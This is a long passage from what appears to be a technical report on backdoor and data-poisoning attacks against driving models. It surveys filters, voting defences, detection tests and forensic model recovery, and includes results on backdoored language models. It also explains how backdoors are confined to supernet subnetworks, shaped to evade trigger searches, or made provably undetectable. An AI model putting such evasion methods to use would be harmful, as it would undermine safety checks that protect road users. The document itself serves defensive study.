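Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead. Suppose a class has $n$ examples, and $R_i$ is the list of features for example $i$. The developer first centres the features by subtracting the class average $\bar R$ from each list. The next step is to find $v$, the direction in which the centred features vary most. The score is the squared distance of each example from the average along that direction:

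$$s_i = \big((R_i - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again from scratch.

If a small group of poisoned examples lies far from the rest, the gap between the two groups is the largest source of variation, so $v$ points along it. For example, if 95 clean examples are at position 0 on a line and five poisoned ones are at position 10, the average is 0.5, so each clean example scores 0.25 and each poisoned one 90.25.

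Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. In their main results, their method cut the attack's success rate from 74–100% to within a percentage point of a clean network's rate. But the developer must guess how many examples are poisoned, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a guess of 250, it discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

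Small amounts of poison are also harder to find this way. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the researchers proved that the method works when the distance between the averages of the clean and poisoned groups is at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation within either group in any direction. At 5% poisoning, that distance is about 11 standard deviations, but at 0.1% it is 77. The method may work with a smaller gap, but a handful of examples adds so little to the total variation that $v$ may point somewhere else.

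### Poison that blends in

Both methods fail when the poisoned examples' features overlap with those of clean ones. Clean-label attacks can cause this overlap because the altered image still belongs to its labeled class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack whose training images don't show the trigger. The filter flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, it found no poisoned images, even though the researchers had specified which class to check.

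Very small triggers can also be a problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10, which barely separates the features. Tran's team defeated single-pixel backdoors, but these seem to have left the most poisoned images behind, up to 57 of 250.

Some networks respond to trigger-like patterns even though their training data was not poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to images with such patterns, and many sets of clean images looked more suspicious than sets that contained the patterns.

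### SAGE and its 22 verified examples

A developer who has already confirmed a few poisoned examples can search for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, did this with 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. They first trained a network on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to produce similar features for images of the same kind. They then used it to compare every unverified image with the 22 verified ones:

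$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau c_{ij}}}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ determines how much more the closest matches count. The result is a weighted share of poisoned matches, and SAGE removes image $i$ if that share is at least one half. Because nothing is trained on the 22 images, the method can't overfit them.

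The researchers tested three clean-label attacks that make a network mislabel one chosen picture, with 500 of the 50,000 images poisoned. SAGE found 96% to 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly removed 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, it found only half of the 250 poisoned images and wrongly removed 0.06% of the clean ones, but the attack's success still fell from 30% to 10%.

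SAGE did less well against backdoors. It reduced the success rates of four clean-label backdoors from 90–94% to 13–46%, but the paper doesn't report how many poisoned images SAGE found in these tests. Activation clustering had almost no effect on three of the four. It cut the success rate of the fourth from 91% to 4%, but clean accuracy fell by five points.

Finding the first two poisoned examples could be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. If 1% of the data is poisoned and a reviewer recognises 14% of the poisoned images, the reviewer must check about 1,400 images on average to find two. If 0.1% is poisoned, the reviewer must check about 14,000. SAGE is therefore most useful to a developer who already has evidence of an attack.

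The clean examples also have to cover every class. When the researchers chose them at random, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 images, compared with about 200 when they represented each class equally. A developer would have to decide what equal representation means for road scenes, which differ in weather, road type and traffic. An attacker might also vary the poisoned examples so that finding two would reveal little about the rest. The researchers haven't tested this.

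### Checking labels with another network's features

Activation clustering and spectral signatures use features from a network trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, showed how much relying on these features can weaken a filter. They studied FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. It chooses labels so that training on them changes the network's weights in a similar way to training on images with the trigger. Changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels made a network classify 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer.

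One of their audits compares each image's label with the labels of the 20 images whose features are most similar. The researchers measured how often the audit scored a randomly chosen mislabelled image higher than a correctly labelled one, where guessing would give 50%. In an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, the figure was 55% with features from the poisoned network and 97% with features from DINOv2, a vision model that had never used these labels. It was 99.5% with features from a network of the original type trained on clean labels. The poisoned network had learned to fit the false labels, so it tended to give mislabelled images features similar to those of other images with the same label.

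A second audit averages the DINOv2 features of each class and flags images closer to another class's average than to their own class's. The table shows how many clean images each method removed to catch 90% of the false labels. SPECTRE is a later refinement of spectral signatures.

| Method | Clean images removed, trucks as deer | Clean images removed, dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages, DINOv2 features | 69 (0.1%) | 2,082 (4.3%) |
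| SPECTRE | 8,555 (17.6%) | Never caught 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 (17.8%) | 23,617 (48.7%) |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 (23.0%) | Never caught 90% |

The researchers used the true labels to find the 90% point, which a developer couldn't do. With a cut-off that doesn't need the true labels, the class-average audit removed about 3,000 images. After retraining, the success rate of the truck attack fell from 99.7% to 0.2%. The success rate of the dog attack fell from 94.7% to 24.3%, compared with 6.1% for a network trained on clean labels.

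A better detection score didn't always mean a safer network. On the dog attack, an established method called Confident Learning ranked false labels slightly better overall than the class-average audit, but the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after retraining, compared with 26% for the class-average audit. The result depends on which images are at the very top of the ranking, because those are the ones the developer removes.

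The class-average audit was also the easiest to evade. It caught 1.4% of the false labels when the attacker knew about it and chose labels to evade it. DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of object in CIFAR-10, so its features may be less useful for lidar scans or unusual road scenes. Since DINOv2 learned from web images, a carmaker would also have to consider whether someone had poisoned it.

### 10,940 flagged clips, 950 of them poisoned

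Even an accurate filter mostly flags clean data when poison is rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 clips, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter that detects 95% of poisoned clips and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags

$$0.95 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000 = 950 + 9{,}990 = 10{,}940$$

clips. Only 950 of these, or 8.7%, are poisoned, and 50 poisoned clips remain in the training data.

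For half of the flagged clips to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. SAGE's results on CIFAR-10 look better because 1% of the images were poisoned, ten times the share in this example. With the same detection and false-alarm rates on the million clips, only 9% to 15% of the clips SAGE flagged would be poisoned.

The developer could discard all 10,940 clips, which are only 1.1% of the data. Having people review them at a minute each would take about 180 hours, but the reviewers might approve clean-label poison. The remaining 50 poisoned clips would probably have been too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested on language models, but an attack on a driving model might need fewer.

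Removing only the clips that both filters flag would reduce the false alarms. If the filters' mistakes were independent, both would flag about 100 clean clips and 903 poisoned ones, leaving 97 poisoned clips in the data. But both filters tend to flag clips that are unusual, so their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent.

### Why driving data is harder to filter

The clean clips that a filter flags will tend to show unusual scenes, such as an overturned lorry, a flooded road or a person in a costume. Developers search their fleets' recordings for these scenes because the car has few other chances to learn from them. If a filter discards 200 of a dataset's 300 clips of overturned lorries, the dataset's size barely changes, but the car may become worse at avoiding such lorries. Developers should therefore count how many clips the filter removes from each kind of scene.

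Exempting rare scenes from the filter would give an attacker an obvious place to hide poisoned examples. Having people review those scenes is safer, though the reviewers may have no similar recordings to compare them with.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are also hard to apply to driving data because they sort examples by class, and one camera frame may contain 12 cars, three pedestrians and a lane boundary. A developer could cut out each labelled object and treat it as a separate example. This might expose a van labelled as a cyclist, but it wouldn't find a van whose box was missing, because there would be nothing to cut out. It might also miss a shrunken box, which would still have the right class.

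Paths have no classes. The developer could group clips by manoeuvre, such as left turns or lane changes, but each group would include many road layouts and speeds, and this variation could hide a small poisoned group. The developer could also train a network on part of the data, use it to predict the boxes or paths in the rest, and review the examples where its predictions differ most from the labels. That might find the van, but it would also flag correctly labelled scenes that are difficult to predict.

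None of the filtering experiments above used a lane detector, a 3D object detector or a planner. The cropped traffic signs were the closest to driving data, and they had only five classes.

### Training many models and letting them vote

BADControl's defences limited the effect of poisoned data without identifying it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) takes a similar approach for image classifiers, with a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the poisoned data looks like.

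One defense divides the training data into groups and trains a separate model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group using only that example's contents, so adding poisoned examples can't change which groups the others are in. Each model then predicts a label for an image, and the most common prediction becomes the final label.

Adding or removing one example changes one group, and so at most one model's vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, then after $m$ such changes the winner has at least $n_1 - m$ and the runner-up has at most $n_2 + m$. The winner is certain to stay ahead as long as

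$$n_1 - m > n_2 + m, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

Suppose 1,000 models classify a sign, and 620 vote "stop", 310 "speed limit" and 70 "warning". The margin is 310 votes, so adding or removing up to 154 training examples could not change the answer. Editing an example counts as one removal and one addition, which can affect two groups, so the same margin protects against up to 77 edits.

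Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the answer for at least half of the test images would stay the same if an attacker added or removed up to nine training images in CIFAR-10, or up to 20 in a set of German traffic signs with about 1,000 images in each of 43 classes. Those 20 images are about 0.05% of the traffic-sign training data.

The guarantee covers a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. If a sticker hides most of a stop sign, clean models may misread it too, and a large margin would only show that the poisoned data didn't cause the error.

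Protection against more poison requires more models, each trained on less data. To tolerate 1,000 added clips in a dataset of a million, the margin must exceed 2,000 votes. Even if every model agreed, the developer would need more than 2,000 models, with fewer than 500 clips each. Tolerating 250 added clips would still require more than 500 models, with fewer than 2,000 clips each. Models trained on so little data would probably drive badly. Even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network can exceed 99% accuracy, while a version of the method that protects only against false labels scored a little over 93%.

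Performance would drop most on rare scenes. Each clip is used to train only one model, so if there were 300 clips of overturned lorries, at least 1,700 of the 2,000 models would vote without having been trained on one.

Training 2,000 small models needn't take much more computing than training one large one, because each trains on only a small part of the data. Running them is a bigger problem, because the car would have to run all 2,000 on every frame. The guarantee also holds only if the same data always produces the same model, so the developer would have to make the graphics processors calculate in a fixed order.

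Voting works for labels but not directly for steering angles, so a developer could take the median of the models' answers instead. If poison changed 100 of 1,000 answers, the median would still lie between roughly the 400th and 600th smallest of the original values. That would prevent a sudden swerve if the unaffected models mostly agreed, but not if half of them steered left around an obstacle and half steered right.

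*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models whose training sets overlap, but this requires training and running more models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs $n$ clean examples to give accurate answers, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible.

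A carmaker could reduce $n$ by starting every model from the same pretrained network, because each model would then need fewer clips to learn to drive. But the guarantee covers only the data that the carmaker divided into groups. If the pretrained network had a backdoor, all 2,000 models could inherit it and vote for the same wrong answer.

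## Can a finished model be tested for a backdoor?

A carmaker that downloads a pretrained network usually can't filter the data behind it, so it has to test the finished network instead. Tests that use the weights have found most of the backdoors in some large trials, including trials on object detectors. But a network that passes may still have a backdoor, and cryptographers have shown that some backdoors would escape every practical test.

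### Neural Cleanse and the smallest change

Someone would have to alter a large part of each image to make a clean sign classifier label every image "speed limit", but a small sticker can be enough if the classifier has a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) based a test, *Neural Cleanse*, on this difference. The tester needs the model's weights and some clean images, but not the training data or a description of the trigger.

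For each class $t$, the test searches for the smallest change that sends all the clean images to that class. The change consists of a mask $m$, which sets how strongly to alter each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern $\Delta$, which supplies the new colours:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term penalises every image that the network doesn't label $t$, and the second penalises a large mask. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it searches, to make the change as small as possible while the network still labels about 99% of the images $t$.

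The size of the change for class $t$ is $s_t$, the sum of its mask values. The test then measures how far each size lies from the median:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{|s_t - \tilde s|}{1.4826 \times \text{median}_k\,|s_k - \tilde s|},$$

where $\tilde s$ is the median size. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its change is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

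Suppose a network has five classes and the changes have sizes 90, 100, 105, 95 and 20. The median is 95. The distances from it are 5, 5, 10, 0 and 75, and the median of those is 5, so the denominator is about 7.4. The last class scores 75/7.4, or about 10, and the test flags it. The class whose change has size 105 scores only 1.3.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested this method on networks that recognize handwritten digits, German traffic signs and faces. The backdoored networks all scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2. The search also recovered a rough version of the trigger, which an engineer can examine.

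The score is less reliable when there are few classes, as in the BadNets sign classifier, which had three. If the changes for three classes have sizes 100, 60 and 20, the smallest scores only 0.7, because the two clean classes differ from each other as much as the suspicious one differs from the median.

The test also assumes that one trigger works on every image. It might miss a sticker that an attacker has made to work only on stop signs, because it searches for a change that also fools the network on other signs, such as warning signs. The tester could search each ordered pair of classes separately, but a network that recognizes 43 kinds of sign would need 1,806 searches.

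### What the TrojAI teams detected

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a large trial of such tests in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. In each round, NIST and its partners prepared a set of networks, some clean and some backdoored. Research teams wrote programs to tell the two kinds apart, and the organisers ran the programs on networks that the teams had not seen.

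The programme's final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, scores each detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column below shows one team's weight-analysis method, for which the report gives results in only some rounds.

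| Networks tested | Best AUC, trigger search and related methods | AUC, weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, five rounds, 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 | – |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | – |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Agents in simple games, two rounds, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Language models, 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Searching for a backdoor trigger takes much longer in an object detector than in a classifier, because a detector evaluates many possible boxes in each image and the trigger could affect any of them. Older methods, including Neural Cleanse, would have taken about 50 hours per network, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

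A team led by Purdue University reduced the time needed for this test to a few minutes with a program called ODSCAN. It first uses some clean images to pick the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. It then places a patch near objects of one class and adjusts it to make the detector label them as the other. After a few steps, it drops the boxes that the patch hardly affects and concentrates on the rest. It flags the network if the finished patch works often enough and the detector is confident enough in the wrong label.

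The team tested ODSCAN on 594 object detectors, of which 290 had backdoors. It classified 94% of all the detectors correctly, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers. Reese and colleagues don't say how many of the roughly 36 mistakes were missed backdoors and how many were false alarms. If both error rates were 6% and one downloaded detector in 100 had a backdoor, 86% of the alarms would be false. A carmaker could investigate a false alarm on one important network, but would find it harder to screen hundreds this way.

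The report describes ODSCAN as searching for a patch that changes an object's class. This search might not find the MOBA backdoor, which shrinks a vehicle's box without changing its class. The rounds in the table also didn't include lidar data, lane detectors or driving planners.

### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

Another approach needs no images. A developer collects many networks, some clean and some with known backdoors, and calculates statistics from each network's weights. These include the weights' average and spread, and the singular values of each layer, which describe how strongly the layer can stretch its input. A second, much smaller program then learns which combinations of these numbers go with a backdoor.

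This method is usually fast, and it worked well on malware detectors and game-playing agents. On the object detectors of 2023, its AUC was only 0.75. Its developers also found that detection became less accurate as networks grew, even with the same dataset and trigger type. A backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny weight changes, which stand out less than the bigger changes needed in a small one. The developers warn that other factors may contribute. For instance, a bigger network yields more statistics, so the second program needs more examples to learn from.

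Getting those examples would be hard for a carmaker. One TrojAI training set contained 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. Training hundreds of copies of a driving model with billions of weights, and planting backdoors in half of them, would cost far more. The carmaker could fine-tune copies of one model instead, but the backdoors in those copies might not resemble one that an attacker had planted during the original training.

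The examples also have to resemble the network under test. NIST took detection programs from three rounds of image classification and ran them on networks from the other rounds. One team's programs did well in the third round but poorly on networks from the second and fourth. Another team's later programs transferred better to networks from earlier rounds, so the problem may be partly solvable. Still, a good score on one set of networks is weak evidence that a program will work on a network with a different design or a new type of trigger.

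### False alarms from clean networks

Trigger searches sometimes find a real weakness that nobody planted. A network may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and then respond to a patch of grass as if it were part of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. In object detection, clean networks often have patches that fool them more than half the time. ODSCAN's reconstructions of planted triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone can't always distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural trojan.

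Ex-Ray compares the trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. It finds the smallest group of neurons that distinguishes the classes. Swapping those neurons' values between an image of a stop sign and one of a speed-limit sign, for example, also swaps the labels. If the trigger acts mainly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one trigger search by 17% to 41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

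For a carmaker, dismissing natural trojans could be a mistake. If a small patch makes a network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the network is unsafe whether or not someone planted the flaw. Intent matters when deciding whether to investigate a supplier, but in either case the carmaker should fix the network or leave it out of the car.

Attackers can also make a trigger harder to find. Most planted triggers still work when altered slightly, which helps a search find them step by step. A TrojAI team showed that a backdoor doesn't need this tolerance by building one, GRASP, that evaded such searches. An attacker can also train a network to ignore patches that only resemble the trigger.

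A trigger that precise would be less reliable on the road, where a sticker has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, as the lane-detection attacks showed. A trigger that tolerates this variation may be easier to find by searching. The TrojAI results don't test this trade-off with real objects, but the trade-off suggests that a backdoor built for the road can't be as precise as one that the attacker activates by changing a digital image.

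A search for a small patch is poorly suited to finding triggers such as rain or fog, which cover the whole image. FeatureRE, another method from the programme, searches the network's internal features as well as the image's pixels. It detected backdoors with 93% accuracy in tests that included triggers that changed an image's overall style. Triggers that differ for every image are even harder to find, and Abbasi and colleagues report that methods for reconstructing a trigger perform poorly on them.

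### Tests for driving agents and sealed computers

The TrojAI tests closest to driving decisions used agents that had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One detection method measured how much slight changes to each part of an agent's view changed its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. Seeing lava ahead made a clean agent less likely to move forward, but nothing in the view had that effect on the backdoored agent shown as an example. A classifier trained on these measurements had an AUC of at least 0.98, even on new layouts it had not been adjusted for.

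The MetaDrive agents that Chen and colleagues backdoored were also small networks trained by reinforcement learning, so a similar test might work on them. But their trigger was a sequence of movements by other cars, and a test on single moments might not reveal it. The TrojAI report includes no trials of the method on traffic.

A tester with only black-box access can't use the model's weights to work out how to adjust a patch. The tester can still try many patches and observe the model's outputs, but needs far more trials than a tester who has the weights.

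If the model produces text, the tester can search for the attacker's answer instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the start of the attacker's sentence, a backdoored model tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT, another program from the Purdue-led team, tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible start and looks for a sentence whose remaining tokens consistently get such high probability.

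The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, including three it could access only through OpenAI's online service, and BAIT achieved an average AUC of 0.98. This approach might catch a backdoor like the one by Wang, Liang and colleagues, which added chosen text to a driving model's answers. It has no obvious equivalent for a model that outputs a path, because a left turn that is dangerous in one situation is correct at many junctions. Reese and colleagues also warn that subtler attacks on language models, such as those triggered by an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, remain unsolved.

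### Checking images while the car drives

The tests described so far examine a network before anyone uses it. A run-time check examines each input as it arrives and only has to recognise a trigger when one appears. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed a well-known run-time check in *STRIP*.

STRIP blends the incoming image with, say, 100 other pictures and asks the network to label each blend. An ordinary stop sign mixed with other pictures gives varied and uncertain answers. If the sign carries a trigger, the network may answer "speed limit" almost every time, because the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. STRIP measures the variety by the average entropy of the $N$ answers:

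$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c},$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$ for blend $n$. With three equally likely classes, the entropy is 1.58. If the network gives one class 98% and the other two 1% each, it is 0.16. STRIP rejects an image whose entropy is unusually low.

In tests on digits, small pictures and traffic signs, the method missed fewer than 1% of triggered images when set to reject 1% of clean ones. That false-alarm rate is good for a laboratory test but high for a car, where a camera taking ten frames a second would produce one false alarm every ten seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of them, but not all, because consecutive frames look alike and tend to produce the same mistakes. The 100 blends also need 100 extra calculations for each image, or 1,000 a second at this frame rate.

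STRIP, like Neural Cleanse, can miss a trigger that works only on stop signs. Blending the image with other pictures may hide the stop sign and keep the trigger from working, so the model's answers vary as they would for a clean image.

SRI International, another TrojAI participant, trained a network to make the decision by comparing the classifier's internal response to a new image with its responses to 300 reference images. The network was right about 90% of the time on street-sign classifiers, and 81% of the time with only one reference image. In a separate TrojAI round, the attack still succeeded on 20% of triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images, which falls whenever the check wrongly rejects one, was 91% for clean classifiers and 84% for backdoored ones.

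Other checks blur or distort an image slightly and look for inconsistent answers. Abbasi and colleagues note that run-time checks add delay and false alarms, and that attackers can design triggers to survive the distortions. Some checks look for the part of an image that most influences the answer, but researchers at Boston University found that triggers in object detection usually don't stand out this way.

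A car also needs a safe response to an alarm. Ignoring a suspicious image of a stop sign could be as dangerous as misreading it. The software could instead consult a map or another sensor, or slow the car down. But if an alarm slows the car, an attacker could use harmless-looking stickers to make cars brake.

### VillainNet and the 10^19 subnetworks

VillainNet, the backdoor behind the headlines about hostage taxis, makes testing harder because it is planted in a supernet, a model that switches between too many subnetworks for a defender to test. The subnetworks differ in the number and width of their layers, and one family of supernets has up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks.

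The subnetworks all use parts of the same set of weights, so an ordinary backdoor spreads through them. When Oygenblik and colleagues poisoned a whole supernet, the trigger worked in practically every subnetwork they tried. The backdoor also spread when they trained only one subnetwork on the poisoned images, and the trigger worked more than half the time in most of the larger subnetworks. A defender could have found the backdoor by testing almost any of these subnetworks.

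To confine the backdoor, the researchers trained the target subnetwork $s$ alongside randomly chosen others. At each step, they showed both $s$ and a random subnetwork $r$ the same triggered images, but with different labels:

$$\ell = \delta(s,r)\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_r(T(x)),\,y\big) + p\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_s(T(x)),\,t\big).$$

The second term trains the target to give the attacker's label $t$. The first trains the other subnetwork to ignore the trigger and give the correct label $y$. $p$ balances the two goals, and $\delta$ adjusts how strongly training corrects each subnetwork based on how that subnetwork compares with the target.

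The researchers tried three versions of $\delta$, based respectively on the amount of calculation a subnetwork needs, the differences in its layers, and the weights it shares with the target. They also tried leaving $\delta$ out. The first version lets the backdoor spread to subnetworks that need a similar amount of calculation, which makes it easier to find but more likely to be in use when the attacker needs it.

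They then sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each poisoned supernet and counted how many showed the backdoor. The table gives the average number of random draws needed to find a subnetwork with the backdoor, calculated from those counts.

| Target subnetwork | No $\delta$ | Amount of calculation | Differences in layers | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 100 | 23 | 167 | 77 |
| Medium | 22 | 15 | 31 | 36 |
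| Largest | 23 | 15 | 28 | 250 |

The average of the twelve figures is about 66. If each draw has a 1 in 66 chance of finding the backdoor and the draws are independent, the number $k$ needed for 95% confidence satisfies

$$1 - \left(1-\tfrac{1}{66}\right)^k \ge 0.95,$$

which gives 197 draws. In the easiest cases, about 44 would be enough, while the hardest would take about 750. These figures come from one supernet trained on traffic signs. In the wider set of 24 experiments, which also used small pictures of animals and vehicles, the backdoor sometimes escaped. It worked 99% of the time in the smallest subnetwork in one case and 72% in the largest in another, although neither was the target. None of the experiments used a vehicle.

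The 66 draws probably understate the work a real defender would have to do. The researchers knew the trigger and measured how often it worked. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above that of a clean supernet. In the hardest case, that threshold was about 4% by their published figures, compared with 3% for a clean supernet, and the trigger worked at most 11% of the time in any of the 1,000 subnetworks. A defender who had to discover the trigger with a method like Neural Cleanse would probably find nothing in a subnetwork where it worked so rarely.

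But a defender can choose which subnetworks to test instead of sampling at random. The backdoor can affect the car only if the car runs the target subnetwork or one very like it, so an engineer who can read the switching software could list the subnetworks it can select and test each one. If there are 20, the other $10^{19}$ don't need testing. The engineer would probably start with the smallest, medium and largest subnetworks, which were the targets in the table.

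Oygenblik and colleagues make a similar point about the attacker, who has to know how the car selects among its $10^{19}$ subnetworks, because a target chosen without that knowledge would almost never be in use. Carmakers could make testing practical by limiting the car to a short, fixed list of subnetworks. An outside inspector with a sealed computer would have a harder task, because they couldn't choose which subnetwork to run and would have to recreate the conditions that make the car switch to it.

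### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a case like the BadNets scenario, in which a customer pays a dishonest firm to train a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they proved that the firm could plant a backdoor that no test could detect in a practical amount of time, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

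They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. For every such test $D$, which outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored})=1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean})=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n).$$

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a number that works like the length of a cryptographic key. The term $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. For large $n$, the best efficient test therefore does barely better than a coin toss.

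Their first construction defeats black-box testing and can be added to any model. It uses a digital signature, like the one that protects a clip from the data logger. The attacker adds a component that reads fine details of the input as a message and a signature. The model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and its normal answer otherwise. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, which carmakers already rely on when they sign software updates.

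An inspector with white-box access might notice the component that checks signatures. The second construction removes this clue, but the proof covers only some simple models. In one type, called random Fourier features, the numbers in the first layer are drawn at random and only the last layer is trained. The dishonest firm draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction, then runs the normal training procedure on clean data. Anyone who knows that direction can change the model's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly.

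Detecting this backdoor would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers have shown that this problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They believe even quantum computers can't solve those lattice problems efficiently. For a network with one hidden layer, the researchers gave a similar construction based on a different assumption. If someone found a fast way to solve these problems, the proofs would no longer apply.

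If the assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify every model as free of backdoors. Neural Cleanse and ODSCAN have still found many backdoors. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the training or its random numbers. A dishonest labelling firm that deletes the box around a van controls neither, so the proofs don't show that its backdoor would be undetectable. They also don't give a white-box construction for the deep networks that detect objects and plan paths.

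These triggers, like ImpNet's secret pattern, would be hard to use on a road. The signature depends on exact details of the input, which camera noise would probably destroy. The second construction also relies on precise digital changes to the input, and the researchers didn't test whether a printed object could produce them.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a customer could also take some control away from the trainer by supplying the random numbers and requiring a mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed training procedure on them. Producing such a proof for a large driving network would take much more computing. Adding random noise to each input before it reaches the model requires less computing and may disrupt a precise trigger, but it can also make the model less accurate. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that weakening a possible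 backdoor may be practical even when nobody can reliably detect it.

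## After a crash, can the attack be traced?

Suppose a self-driving car reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign and hits another car at a junction. To trace the crash to an attacker, investigators have to recover the exact model that was driving, show that the misreading came from a backdoor and not an ordinary error, find the data or code that created the backdoor, and work out who supplied it. Each step depends on the one before. If each had an 80% chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be only 41%.

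Researchers have tested methods for the technical steps of tracing an attack on small networks, often with good results. None of the experiments below started from a real crash or identified an attacker. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which proposes a procedure for investigating AI systems after an incident, calls the existing methods and tools immature.

### Recovering the model that was driving

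If every car in a fleet runs the same released network, an investigator can hash the file in the crashed car and compare the result with the developer's record. If the hashes match, the investigator can normally test the developer's copy instead of the car's. That copy is not enough if the car continues to train its network on the road, or if an intruder has changed the weights in memory. *ROBBIN* (2026) describes a backdoor that exists only in the running copy of a model and disappears when the computer reloads the model, so tests on a stored copy would not find it.

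Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, presented a tool that rebuilds a network from the computer's memory. The investigator first copies the main memory, which the central processor (CPU) uses, and the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the network's calculations. The GPU's memory usually holds the weights, but only as long runs of numbers with nothing to mark where one layer ends and the next begins. The information needed to divide them up is in main memory, so the tool uses both copies:

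1. It finds the running Python program in main memory and searches the objects that Python is keeping track of for one that looks like a neural network.
2. It reads the name, type and shape of each layer from that object.
3. It searches for blocks of weights that fit those descriptions, and discards blocks that the program has already released.
4. It follows the address of each remaining block, into GPU memory if necessary, and copies the weights.
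5. It puts the weights into an empty network of the same design on the investigator's computer.

In one network, for example, the tool found three candidates for the first layer. It kept the one that had the right shape, with 864 weights, and an address pointing to a valid part of GPU memory.

The researchers tested the tool on five types of network, each in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch, the two most popular frameworks for building networks. It recovered every layer and weight of all 30 networks, and each rebuilt network had the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took one to 11 minutes with PyTorch and 17 minutes to six hours with TensorFlow, which connects a model to its weights less directly. The largest network had 95 million weights, while NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model has about 110 times as many.

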